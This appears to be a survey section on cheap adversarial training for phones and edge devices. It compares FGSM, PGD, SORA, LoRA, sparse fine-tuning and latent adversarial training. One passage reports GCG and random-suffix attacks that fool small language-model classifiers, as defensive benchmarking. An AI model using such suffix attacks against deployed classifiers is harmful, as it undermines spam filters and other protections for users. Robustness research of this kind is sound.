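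Their measurements for a much smaller network can also be used to estimate energy. A version of VGG-19 cut to 5% of its original size took 533 minutes and 128 kJ to train normally, and 1,543 minutes and 522 kJ with AugMix. By the same multiplication, PGD-10 would take between three and four days and 1,000 to 1,400 kJ, or 18 to 25 full charges of an iPhone 17 Pro. This estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. A network with a twentieth of the weights should have trained much faster, so part of the 533 minutes probably went on loading images and other fixed work that an attack does not repeat.

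These costs are for training from scratch, with 160 passes over 50,000 images. Adapting an existing model with ten passes over 500 of a user's photographs takes 1/1,600 of the work, or about four to six minutes for the full VGG-19 if the images are as small as CIFAR-10's. At 224 by 224 pixels, each image has 49 times as many pixels, and the same job would take three to five hours if it fits in memory. That is slow but possible, at least on a board with a fan and a power cable.

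### Batteries and heat

Geyko and colleagues measured complete training runs on an iPhone 17 Pro, using a language model with 3 billion weights stored at 4 bits each. The training included no adversarial attacks, so the results show how a phone performs during hours of continuous computation without the extra work that attacks would add.

Memory was less of an obstacle than older figures suggest. With special permission from Apple, the app could use about 6 GB of the phone's 12 GB, whereas earlier work gave 512 MB as a typical limit for a single app. Heat was a serious obstacle, slowing training from 166 tokens (pieces of words) per second to between 83 and 89, with half of the drop in the first six minutes. A one- or two-minute benchmark will therefore overstate a phone's sustained training speed by about a factor of two.

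Letting the phone rest slowed training overall. The team tried pauses of one and three seconds after every step, and ten-minute bursts with two-minute breaks. On each schedule, the phone completed 8 to 22% fewer steps per hour than it did without breaks. It was already giving off as much heat as its case allowed, and the extra speed after a pause did not make up for the time lost.

During training the phone drew a steady 4.0 to 4.2 watts. A run on one user's 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and used 47% of a charge, and a run on 987 reviews drained a full battery just over halfway through. If PGD-10 multiplied the time and energy by 11, as the count for LoRA suggests, the run on 405 reviews would take about 19 hours and more than five full charges. This estimate assumes that the attack changes the numbers that represent words inside the model, because the words themselves can't be changed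 by small amounts.

Other phones draw more power. *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026) reports 13.3 to 13.8 watts for training that used a phone's neural processor, a part of the chip built for running neural networks, and about 11 watts for training on the main processor. The neural processor still used only a third of the energy per token because it was much faster. Most attempts to train on the graphics processor crashed. On one phone all four failed, one with the processor at 54 °C.

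Plugging in a phone may not stop training from draining its battery, and it can slow the training down. *Cross3DGS* (2026) describes training 3D scene models on phones and tablets in runs of several hours. Neither of the Android chargers tested could supply as much power as the device used. One device kept using its battery even at 100% charge. In another run, the typical training step slowed from 355 to 512 milliseconds when charging began partway through. The iPhone slowed by only 5 to 10% when plugged in.

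iOS does not let an app run a long training job in the background overnight, while the phone charges and its owner sleeps. Geyko and colleagues found that their app lost access to the graphics processor within seconds of leaving the foreground, so the screen had to stay on for the whole run, and work that iOS schedules for charging periods gets a few minutes and no graphics processor. Android lets an app keep working in the background and gives it a forecast of how close the phone is to overheating.

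## Making the attack step cheaper

PGD-10 training spends ten of its eleven forward-backward passes per batch on building adversarial images, so the attack is the obvious place to save compute. Single-step adversarial training builds them with one FGSM step and then updates the weights as usual, which takes two forward and two backward passes in total. Counting a forward pass as one unit, as before, a single-step update takes 5 units and a PGD-10 update takes 23, or 4.6 times as much.

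Real training runs save a little less. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) reimplemented more than twenty fast methods in one codebase and used each to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Training took 1,902 seconds with FGSM from a random starting point and 6,954 seconds with PGD, or 3.7 times as long. Peak memory was about the same, at 1.39 GB with FGSM and 1.30 GB with PGD, so a faster attack won't make a model fit on a device with too little memory.

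### How single-step training collapses

Plain FGSM training has a well-known failure called catastrophic overfitting, in which the model keeps resisting the single-step attack but its accuracy under PGD drops to almost nothing. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, reproduced it with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single pass through the training data. Pan repeated the run, saving the weights every few dozen batches, and found that the collapse took about 75 batches. Over one stretch of 100 batches, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, so a developer who watched only the training log would have thought the model was improving.

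The cause is the fixed size of the FGSM step. Training checks the loss only where the step lands, so the network can lower the loss there without lowering it between that point and the original image. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) calls this epsilon overfitting. In its example, a collapsed network classified 91% of images correctly when FGSM changed each colour value by 5/255, but only 38% when the change was 3/255. A network that was robust at 5/255 would also be robust at 3/255, because the larger limit allows every smaller change. PGD, which can make changes smaller than the limit, cut accuracy to below 0.2% at both limits.

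The collapse also disables the attack that is supposed to prevent it. Pan measured the cosine similarity between the FGSM and PGD directions, which is 1 when they match and 0 when they are perpendicular. It fell from 0.82 to 0.00, after which the program was in effect training on clean images. This is gradient masking again, and a short PGD run does not expose it. Accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while PGD-10 was defeating the model.

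Further training doesn't restore the lost robustness. Pan's explanation is that the training loss barely changes when robustness collapses, so minimising it does little to move the weights back. He kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust while the weights themselves collapsed. When he moved in a straight line from the average to the collapsed weights, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level, while robustness dropped by 69 to 77%.

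Two papers describe the same collapse by what the network learns. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), a collapsed network has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the FGSM pattern to a backdoor trigger, a mark that the network learns to react to instead of the picture. Both accounts are compatible with the bent loss surface.

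### Random starts, gradient alignment and weight averaging

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter introduced the first widely used fix, which adds random noise to each image before the FGSM step. The noise varies the size and direction of the final change, so the network can't overfit to a single one. In 2022, de Jorge and colleagues introduced a variant called N-FGSM, which doubles the noise and doesn't clip the result to the perturbation limit.

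Andriushchenko and Flammarion took another route in 2020 with GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\Omega = 1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x),\ \nabla_x L(x+\eta)\big)$$

Here η is random noise within the limit. The penalty is zero when the gradient points the same way at the image and at a random point nearby. If the gradient's direction barely changes within the limit, one large step ends up about where many small ones would.

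Both repairs are less dependable than their early results suggested. Teymourian and colleagues tested them with the same settings on several networks and datasets. With random starts, one 18-layer network reached 42.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A similar network averaged 14% over three runs, evidently because two of the three collapsed, and a wider one scored zero. GradAlign worked on all four convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy was below 2% on PathMNIST, a set of small medical images of tissue. It is also slow. In the benchmark by Pan and Yao it took 5,612 seconds, 81% of the time for PGD, because the program has to differentiate through the gradients in its penalty.

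Neither repair helps against an attacker who can change only a few pixels but can change them a lot. Such an attack resembles a sticker more closely than attacks under the usual limit do. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) reports that training with a one-step version of this attack gave 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change 20 pixels, compared with 36.2% when training used 20 steps. A single step picks the wrong pixels, and adjusting the step size does not help. Combining softer labels with a loss that weighs clean and altered images separately prevented the collapse.

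Pan's own remedy resets the weights. After each pass through the training data, the program tests the model with PGD-10 on held-out images. If accuracy has dropped too far below its best value, the program replaces the weights with their running average. This works only if the average hasn't collapsed too. Under plain FGSM training, the weights keep drifting in the same direction and the average eventually follows, so the reset fails. Pan therefore combined the reset with a loss that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images, which requires a third forward pass. Half the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset but none did with it, and the models trained with it averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

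PGD training with weight averaging scored 50.49% in the benchmark by Pan and Yao, so the method that needs less compute scored almost as well. Without averaging, PGD training scored 44.33%. Averaging therefore added about six points while increasing training time by 1%, a bigger gain than most of the differences between competing attack steps. It stores a second copy of the weights, which takes about 45 MB for ResNet-18, much less memory than the activations use.

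### Fine-tuning a model that is already robust

All the collapses above happened in networks trained from random weights. A device would more likely adapt a pretrained model, and plain FGSM does much better in that setting. In *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?*, Zhao and Bagchi (2025) fine-tuned two image transformers, Swin-B and ViT-B/16, that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. They used five datasets (Caltech-256, Stanford Dogs, Oxford Flowers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and on each compared FGSM with PGD-7 under four ways of fine-tuning, from training every weight to training only the last layer.

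With Swin-B, training with FGSM instead of PGD took a quarter of the time and lowered robust accuracy, measured with PGD-10, by an average of 0.39 points at ε = 4/255 and 1.39 points at 8/255. Clean accuracy was 0.35 and 1.21 points higher, respectively. ViT-B/16 lost slightly more robust accuracy, 1.85 points at 8/255. These figures are each run's best results on the test images, so they could hide a collapse later in training, but Zhao and Bagchi report that no run collapsed at either limit. They also ran AutoAttack on models for two of the datasets, Dogs and Flowers, using 1,000 test images, and found an average gap between FGSM and PGD of at most half a point.

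The fixes from previous years did not help here. On Caltech-256 at 8/255, plain FGSM and GradAlign both averaged 53.68%, but GradAlign took 51% longer. When every weight was trainable, problems began only at 12/255, and at 16/255 FGSM fell ten points behind PGD. With only the last layer trainable, FGSM stayed stable up to 32/255. Zhao and Bagchi suspect that a model with fewer trainable weights has fewer ways to collapse.

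Their timings on an NVIDIA A100 server GPU also closely match the unit counts in the previous section. Those counts predict that PGD-7 takes 3.4 times as long as FGSM when all weights train and 5 times as long when only the last layer does, and the measured ratios on Caltech-256 were 3.5 and 5.2.

It is less clear how much of the stability comes from the robust starting point. Teymourian and colleagues trained a small transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, and it did not collapse either, so transformers may be less prone to collapse. But the same kind of transformer did collapse on PathMNIST, where its accuracy under PGD-10 fell to 8%. The five datasets that Zhao and Bagchi used all contain everyday photographs, much like ImageNet. Their result is therefore stronger evidence for a phone that adapts to its owner's pictures of pets and plants than for a medical device whose images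 look nothing like the pretraining data.

### SORA: choosing the step size from a gradient the program already has

A single step fails when it overshoots the place where the loss is highest. SORA, the method that Teymourian and colleagues propose, estimates how far to step without any additional passes. Let g be the gradient at the starting point and p its sign, the direction in which FGSM moves. A parabola approximates the loss along that direction:

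$$L(x+\alpha p)\approx L(x)+\alpha\,\|g\|_1+\tfrac{\alpha^2}{2}\,p^{T}Hp$$

‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values and gives the slope at the start. H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss surface curves. If the surface curves downwards, the parabola has a peak, and the best step ends there.

Nobody can afford to compute H for every batch, but the parabola needs only the change in slope between two points. The program measures the slope once at the start, for the attack. It can measure it again at the altered image, because the weight update already sends a gradient back through the network, and one more layer brings it to the pixels. If g′ is this second gradient, the ratio of the new slope to the old one is v, and the step size follows from it:

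$$v=\frac{p^{T}g'}{\|g\|_1},\qquad \alpha^{*}=\min\left(2\varepsilon,\ \frac{0.02}{1-v}\right)$$

With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 8/255, the step is 16/255, the maximum, when the surface keeps 90% of its slope, about 10/255 when it keeps half, and about 5/255 when it keeps none. Each colour value then gets its own random step between zero and α*, so the network never trains on the same change twice.

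The second gradient is computed too late to use on the batch that produced it, so SORA keeps a running average of v and applies it to the next batch. This assumes that the weights have barely changed and that other images have similar curvature. The same two gradients also give an early warning without computing another gradient, since their cosine similarity began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged.

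These are accuracies under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 for one 18-layer network, PreActResNet-18, as Teymourian and colleagues report them:

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| FGSM with a random start | 42.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| GradAlign | 42.5% | 20.7% | 0.8% |
| N-FGSM | 44.0% | 21.8% | 1.9% |
| SORA | 43.8% | 21.6% | 35.5% |
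| PGD-2 | 42.3% | 20.7% | 40.8% |
| PGD-10 | 46.2% | 22.9% | 50.7% |

SORA is no better than N-FGSM on the two CIFAR datasets. Its computed step size stayed at the maximum almost from the start, so the curvature estimate had almost no effect. On PathMNIST, however, removing the computed step size reduced accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%.

PGD-2, the simplest competitor to SORA, takes one more attack step (7 units against 5) but beats it by five points on PathMNIST, with about the same clean accuracy. A second step may be the better choice for a device with unfamiliar data and a little time to spare.

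SORA's main advantage is that it needs no tuning. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1% but lowered it on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%. Finding the right setting for each dataset takes several training runs, which phone owners won't do and manufacturers can't do for them without seeing the data.

### The Householder method: no gradient with respect to the pixels

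Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, remove the attack altogether for networks that use ReLU. As long as the same units stay active, such a network is a chain of multiplications and additions. The directions in which it reacts most strongly depend on the weights and on which units are active, both of which are available after a forward pass.

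At each layer the program takes the difference between the values after ReLU and before it. If a layer holds 2 and −3, ReLU turns them into 2 and 0, and the difference is 0 and 3. The program passes this difference through the remaining layers with their ReLUs switched off and gets a vector φ the size of the network's output. One such vector comes from every ReLU layer. (The name refers to Householder reflections, the mirror operations that Johnson and Rim use to derive these vectors.) The training loss then includes a penalty for each one:

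$$L\big(f(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_{\ell} L\big(f(x)+\gamma\,\phi_\ell,\ \hat{y}(x)\big)$$

Here f(x) is the network's output, ŷ(x) is its current prediction, λ is the weight of the penalty, and γ is a random number between −1 and 1. The penalty is large when adding φ to the output would change the prediction, so training shrinks these vectors until adding them no longer changes it.

Johnson and Rim tested the underlying idea on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits measuring 28 by 28 pixels. Their network yields seven matching directions among the pixels. AutoAttack defeated an ordinary network on 28.0% of the digits. Its success rate fell to 9.2% when the team removed the part of each attack that lay along those seven directions, compared with 25.4% when they removed seven random directions.

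Training took 12.7 seconds per pass through the data on an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU, with batches of 30. Ordinary training took about 5.4 seconds and each PGD step added 2.65, so the method added as much time as 2.8 PGD steps. Each pass was 8.7 times faster than with the 40 PGD steps common on MNIST, but 63% longer than with a single step (7.8 seconds). The final model was the best of 25 training runs from different random weights, and the time per pass doesn't account for the other 24.

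The robustness results are modest. Johnson and Rim limit the overall size of the attacker's change relative to the image. At a limit of 2%, their model scored 98.97% under AutoAttack, against 99.02% for PGD-40 training and 98.96% for PGD-3. These scores are practically equal, but the undefended network scored 98.63%, so there was little robustness to gain. At 7.5%, the limit used in training, the new method scored 94.9%, PGD-3 96.2%, PGD-40 96.6% and the undefended network 88.4%. At 15%, the new method scored 60.3% and PGD-3 72.5%. Under the usual per-pixel limit, the new method trailed at every setting, as expected, because its directions describe the network only close to the original image. PGD-3 needs about as much computation and defends better, so for now the new method mainly shows that robust training can work without pixel gradients.

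### What may change on a phone

Every timing here comes from a desktop or server GPU:

| Method | Forward / backward passes per update | Extra memory | Strongest attack tested | Timed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 11 / 11 | None | AutoAttack | RTX 4090 |
| FGSM with a random start | 2 / 2 | None | AutoAttack | RTX 4090 |
| GradAlign | 3 / 2, plus differentiating through gradients | 45% more than FGSM in the benchmark by Pan and Yao | AutoAttack | RTX 4090 |
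| FGSM fine-tuning of a robust model | 2 / 2 | None | AutoAttack, on two of five collections | A100 |
| SORA | 2 / 2 | Almost none | AutoAttack | RTX 4090 |
| Householder method | 1 / 1, with a forward pass several times longer | Results of the partial passes | AutoAttack, on MNIST only | RTX 3090 |

The saving from a single step could be larger on a phone than on these GPUs. If the training job needs memory swapping, a single-step update makes two round trips to storage instead of eleven. For the VGG16 example in the previous section, that would cut swapping time from 3.5 seconds per batch to about 0.6.

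An FGSM step doubles the computation in LoRA training, so the iPhone run on 405 product reviews would take about 3.5 hours and nearly one full battery charge, instead of the 19 hours and more than five charges estimated for PGD-10. On the Jetson board, training VGG19 from scratch would take 20 to 27 hours instead of four to five days.

The Householder method is probably the least suitable for a phone. It adds work to the pass that updates the weights, when the program has to keep the stored activations, whereas an attack step can do without most of them. The added work also grows with the number of layers, and the test network had only four before the team rewrote its pooling layers as ReLUs.

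Detecting a collapse is also harder on a device. The benchmark by Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 labelled images to choose the best model, and Pan's reset depends on the same kind of test. A user may not have 1,000 suitable photographs, let alone labelled ones to spare. SORA's alarm uses only the training batches, so it is more practical here than a periodic PGD test.

A short adaptation job may end before a collapse can happen. In the runs by Pan and by Teymourian and colleagues, collapse came after thousands of batches, whereas ten passes over 500 photographs in batches of 32 take only about 160. Plain FGSM is therefore a reasonable first choice for adapting a robust model on a phone, especially given the stability that Zhao and Bagchi found, though nobody in these studies has tried it on one.

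## Robust fine-tuning on a single device

A single-step attack shortens adversarial training but leaves peak memory almost unchanged, because the step that updates the weights uses most of that memory. A device can reduce the memory needed for this step by training only a small part of a pretrained model. Once it has the model, it can train on its own data without a server.

### LoRA and LoRA-FA

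LoRA freezes a layer's weight matrix W and adds two thin matrices, A and B. If a is the layer's input activations, the output becomes

$$a' = aW + aAB$$

In ViT-B, a standard image transformer with 85 million weights, a typical W has 768 rows and 768 columns, or about 590,000 weights. With a rank of 32, A is 768 by 32 and B is 32 by 768, so there are about 49,000 weights to train. A starts with random values and B with zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, the program can add AB to W so that the finished model runs as fast as the original.

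Freezing W saves the memory for its gradient and for the running averages of past gradients. It saves less on activations, as the gradients of the two added matrices show. With g for the gradient of the loss with respect to a′, they are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}=a^{T}gB^{T}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial B}=(aA)^{T}g$$

To train A, the program has to keep a, which is 768 numbers for every patch of the image, but to train B it needs only aA, which is 32 numbers per patch. LoRA-FA leaves A at its random starting values and trains only B, so the program can discard a and store aA, which is 24 times smaller.

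Total memory falls by much less than that, because a transformer must also store values from its attention, normalisation and smooth nonlinear layers to backpropagate through them, whichever weights are frozen. LoRA-FA saves memory only during the weight update, since an attack step doesn't need the layer input *a* under any of these methods.

Neither method greatly reduces the computation the attack needs. By the earlier count, a PGD-10 training step takes 22 units of computation with LoRA and 23 with full fine-tuning.

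### Training a scattered 5% of the weights

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, add no matrices and instead train a small selection of the model's own weights. To choose them, the program makes one pass through the training data, attacks each batch, and records how strongly the loss on the altered images depends on each weight θᵢ:

$$s_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\ \left|\frac{\partial L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\ \right]$$

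It then trains the 5% of weights with the highest scores and freezes the others. The top 5% accounted for 67.7% of the total score in ViT-B on CIFAR-10, and 43% in ResNet-50, a convolutional network.

Robustness depends heavily on which weights are trained. Training a random 5% of ViT-B's weights gave 11.9% accuracy under the PGD-20 attack. Selecting the 5% using gradients from clean images raised accuracy to 25.4%, and using attacked images instead raised it to 44.4%. Training only the top 1% from the attacked-image selection still gave 43.7%.

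These results are for ViT-B, starting from a model with ordinary ImageNet training and no robustness. TinyImageNet is a set of small images in 200 classes.

| What trains | Trainable weights | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | TinyImageNet, clean | TinyImageNet, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 85.2 million | 85.0% | 41.2% | 58.8% | 14.9% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 4.7 million | 79.5% | 38.6% | 55.5% | 4.9% |
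| Selected weights | 3.1 million | 82.6% | 41.6% | 54.4% | 14.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that robustness needs changes that LoRA's low-rank updates cannot represent. They may be right, but they describe a single learning rate for all their training, and LoRA often needs a different one from full training. Poor tuning could therefore explain some of LoRA's collapse on TinyImageNet. The experiments also don't show how the methods compare when the starting model is already robust. That case is more likely on a phone, and it is the one in which Zhao and Bagchi found FGSM fine-tuning stable.

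Sparse fine-tuning saves memory by keeping gradients and running averages for only a few weights, but it doesn't save computation. The chosen weights are scattered through the network, so the backward pass still computes the full gradient and the program still has to store every layer's input.

The selection pass needs extra memory because it stores a score for every weight. A manufacturer could avoid this by using public images to choose the weights in advance. Selections made with four different attacks overlapped by 83 to 92%, which is encouraging, but the team did not compare selections made with different datasets. The best selection also changes during training. By the tenth pass through the data, only 56% of the weights originally selected would still have ranked in the top 5%.

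### Two sets of memory figures

The other detailed comparison on ViT-B comes from Qi, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Lorica*, who developed a federated method and first tested its fine-tuning step on its own. Both teams used CIFAR-10, but their figures suggest very different savings:

| What trains | Qi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 4.86 GB | 6.55 GiB |
| LoRA | 3.14 GB | 6.13 GiB |
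| LoRA-FA | 1.57 GB | not tested |
| Selected weights | not tested | 5.58 GiB |
| Training time with LoRA, compared with all weights | 16% shorter | 46% longer |

A GiB is about 7% larger than a GB, too small a difference to matter here. LoRA reduced memory use by 35% in one experiment and 6% in the other.

Batch size explains much of why the memory saving is only 6%. One copy of ViT-B's weights takes 0.32 GiB. Wang and colleagues trained with an update rule that keeps one running average per weight, so full training holds three copies (weights, gradients and averages), or 0.95 GiB. The other 5.6 GiB is mostly activations for batches of about 128 images, a size estimated from the reported step times. LoRA can remove at most two of the three copies, and it adds some activations. The team calls this the least favourable setting for its method.

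Freezing weights saves a larger share of memory at the smaller batch sizes a phone would use. With eight images per batch, the same activations would take about 0.35 GiB. Full training would need roughly 1.3 GiB, and training with nearly all the weights frozen would need about 0.7 GiB.

But batch size cannot explain why LoRA saved 1.72 GB in the *Lorica* experiment. Gradients and two running averages for 85 million weights take up 1.02 GB, so at least 0.7 GB of the saving must have come from elsewhere, most likely from activations. A layer without added matrices does not have to store its input for the update. Qi and colleagues trained 2.06 million weights with LoRA, compared with 4.7 million in the other study. Rank-32 matrices on all of ViT-B's attention and feed-forward layers would add up to the larger number, so every large layer in that study probably had to store its input. The training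 steps also differed. *Lorica* used TRADES, whose double update makes activations a larger part of the total memory.

The sparse method saved 0.97 GiB of memory, although gradients and averages for the frozen weights take only about 0.61 GiB. The other 0.36 GiB or so may depend on when the software releases temporary memory.

The LoRA-FA figures are harder to accept. For all four models that Qi and colleagues tested, LoRA-FA used half as much memory as LoRA, to within rounding: 0.49 against 0.98 GB for ResNet18, 0.45 against 0.89 for ViT-T, 1.57 against 3.14 for ViT-B, and 3.32 against 6.63 for ViT-L. Freezing A halves the number of trainable weights but doesn't shrink the frozen model, which takes up 1.17 GB for ViT-L under either method. To halve the total each time, the rest of the memory would have had to shrink by 61% for ViT-L and by 52% for ResNet18. The figures look more as if they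 were calculated than measured separately. Until someone repeats the experiment, LoRA's 3.14 GB is the safer figure for planning with ViT-B.

Wang and colleagues measured slower training steps with LoRA, although by the unit counts LoRA should make adversarial training 4 to 7% faster. They give no reason for the slowdown, and the additional arithmetic is only about 5%. A likely cause is overhead, because each adapted layer runs two more small multiplications in every pass, and a GPU spends a good part of the time for such small jobs on starting them and moving data. A better program could avoid most of this overhead. The weights do not change while the attack runs, so the program could add AB to W once per batch and attack the merged model at full speed.

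The two studies' accuracy results also conflict. In the *Lorica* experiment, LoRA raised ViT-B's robust accuracy from 59.0% to 61.1%, and LoRA-FA raised it to 62.1%. But Qi and colleagues describe robust accuracy only as accuracy on adversarial samples, and the attack was probably weak. The LoRA-FA model's clean accuracy was just 69.4%, so it kept about nine tenths of its correct answers under attack. On the convolutional ResNet18, LoRA lowered robust accuracy by six percentage points.

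### New conditions and attacks together

All these experiments rely on labelled training images, but a camera in use collects unlabelled images under changing conditions. *RobustDA* (Guo, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) presents a retraining method for that situation and reports running it on two Jetson boards.

One example is a network that reads digits and must adapt to 30 new sets of conditions one after another, such as a change from handwritten numerals to house numbers. The device has perhaps ten minutes to adapt each time. In one test, simply combining an existing adaptation method with adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 81.4% to 75.9%, because the two goals required different changes to the same weights.

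*RobustDA* gives each goal its own LoRA matrices. Before the model ships, the manufacturer trains it on clean images, freezes it, and trains a "robust" pair of matrices on adversarial examples. When conditions change, the device adds a new "domain" pair and freezes the older domain pairs. It then works through these steps:

1. It builds a temporary labelling model from the original weights and a weighted mix of the domain matrices, choosing the mix that gives the most confident predictions. It leaves out the robust matrices, because robustness tends to reduce clean accuracy.
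2. It labels the new images with this model and keeps only the confident labels, with a threshold of 0.95 in the team's worked example.
3. It makes PGD-10 examples from the images it kept and trains the new domain matrices and the robust matrices on them.
4. A penalty keeps the new domain matrices from overlapping with the old ones, so that the model does not forget earlier conditions.
5. A second penalty brings the network's internal description of the new images closer to that of the original training images. As reference points, it uses the new images whose loss rises least under attack.

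The last step requires the device to store a small sample of the manufacturer's training images. That does not threaten the user's privacy, but the manufacturer needs the right to distribute them.

With a small convolutional network, the method averaged 81.5% clean accuracy and 47.3% robust accuracy over the 30 changes. Guo and colleagues report average gains of 6.3% in clean accuracy and 11.4% in robust accuracy over 14 other methods. They tested the method against PGD-20 and six other attacks, including FAB and Square from AutoAttack, but scored each attack separately, so the full AutoAttack would give a lower robust accuracy.

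The team trained the other methods until they were about as robust as *RobustDA*, which finished 2.9 times as fast on a Jetson AGX Xavier with 32 GB of memory and 5.4 times as fast on a Jetson Nano with 4 GB. It needed less training to reach that robustness, though each attack still took ten steps. Memory use fell by only 79 MB on the larger board and 35 MB on the smaller one, since small networks have few weights to freeze. The paper doesn't report energy measurements, so the effect on a battery is unknown.

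Few other studies have run PGD-10 training on actual edge hardware. The Nano did so with 4 GB of memory, less than a current phone has, but it had to use batches of 20 images, while the larger board used 100.

### Growing a network, and robustness to bad weather

A device can also save computation by starting with a small network and enlarging it. GEARnn, which Sundaresha and Shanbhag tested on their Jetson Xavier NX, first trains a very small network on clean images. It then widens the layers once, by splitting existing units and adding new ones, and trains the larger network, again on clean images. It trains on distorted copies only in the last phase.

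On average across two networks and two datasets, this took 2.3 times less time and 2.8 times less energy than training a network of the same final size on distorted images from the start. For the small version of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, energy fell from 522 to 155 kJ, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 83.5% on corrupted images and from 93.4% to 92.1% on clean ones.

GEARnn is meant for natural corruptions, and its reduction in computation may not carry over to attacks. Sundaresha and Shanbhag explain their result by the fact that common corruptions, taken together, mostly change an image's coarse patterns, which also hold most of the information in clean images. Adversarial changes are mostly fine-grained, and they warn that starting on clean images may not help against them. If it did help, it would save even more computation in adversarial training than it does for corruptions. In their server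 experiments on CIFAR-10, 81 passes on clean images and 40 on distorted ones replaced 160 on distorted ones. With PGD-10 in place of the distortions, the same schedule would cut computation by about two thirds.

*LoRA-C* (Ding, Cao and colleagues, 2024) adapts LoRA to convolutional networks for outdoor cameras. It uses one pair of thin matrices for each convolutional layer, because a pair for every filter would add too many weights. For a layer with 256 input channels, 256 output channels and 3-by-3 filters, a rank-8 pair trains about 12,000 weights, compared with about 590,000 in the full layer. The adapted ResNet-101 reached 83.4% accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 9.5 points above the standard network. The method was not designed to resist adversarial attacks, and ResNet18 lost six points with LoRA in the *Lorica* test, which suggests that the benefit may not extend to them.

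### Language models small enough for a phone

Latent adversarial training perturbs a language model's activations at a middle layer instead of its input. The attack gradient can stop at that layer, so computing the attack skips part of the backward pass.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, combined this with a very small trainable part. They freeze the whole language model and insert one operation at a middle layer:

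$$\Phi(h)=h+R^{T}(Wh+b-Rh)$$

Here h is the list of numbers that represents one token at that layer. R defines a few directions in h, and the operation replaces the values in those directions with Wh + b. Training adjusts only R, W and b, which make up 0.0085% of the 3 billion parameters in Qwen2.5-3B. The method also reduces computation by running the eight-step attack on a copy of the model with a quarter of its feed-forward units removed.

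The team used the models as classifiers, for example to detect spam. They tested them with GCG, an attack that uses gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to the text, and with randomly chosen strings. These are the results for Qwen2.5-3B, with memory and time from a run on an NVIDIA H200 server GPU and attack success on film reviews:

| Training method | Peak memory | Time per step | GCG succeeds | Random strings succeed |
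|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 99% | 98% |
| Latent attack, all weights train | 56.4 GB | 0.65 s | 10% | 6% |
| Attack on the input numbers, LoRA | 51.2 GB | 0.86 s | 35% | 3% |
| Latent attack, one small operation trains | 14.8 GB | 0.57 s | 26% | 38% |

LoRA trained under 1% of the weights but reduced memory use by only 9%, because the gradient still has to travel back to the model's input and every layer has to keep its activations. The layers before the small operation can discard theirs, which probably accounts for much of the drop to 14.8 GB.

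Placing the operation at a later layer shortens the backward pass, but in tests on a smaller model, late positions defended badly, apparently because the attack had already spread through the network. The operation also has to cover enough of the text. GCG succeeded 61% of the time when the operation covered only the last token, compared with 26% when it covered the last 20.

Robustness is clearly worse than with full training. The success of random strings is also a warning sign, since a gradient-based attack should do better than random strings. He and colleagues suggest that random strings exploit a bias towards one of the two answers, and that GCG does not fully expose this bias. Gradient masking could produce the same pattern.

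At 14.8 GB, training still needs more than twice the 6 GB that Geyko and colleagues could use on an iPhone. Of the 14.8 GB, the model itself takes up about 6 GB at 16 bits per weight, and the rest is used to process batches of four texts of up to 512 tokens each. With 4-bit weights and one text at a time, training might need less than 4 GB, if the remaining memory shrinks in proportion to the batch size. A spam filter would be a sensible first trial because spammers write the text it classifies and want to fool it.

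### What microcontrollers and phones can train

*On-Device Vision Training, Deployment, and Inference on a Thumb-Sized Microcontroller* describes training a network with 20,595 weights on a board that costs 15 to 40 dollars. Training took about 750 kB of memory, more than the chip's 512 kB, so the program kept its large arrays in 8 MB of additional memory on the board. The network learned to tell a blank page, a cup and a pen apart and classified seven of nine held-out images correctly. A training run used about 0.07 watt-hours.

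Other software trains in less memory or on more kinds of chip. According to the same paper, MIT's Tiny Training Engine needs less than 256 kB of memory because it uses low-precision numbers and updates only some of the weights. AIfES, from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, trains convolutional networks on many platforms. The chip maker's libraries for this board only run models that are already trained.

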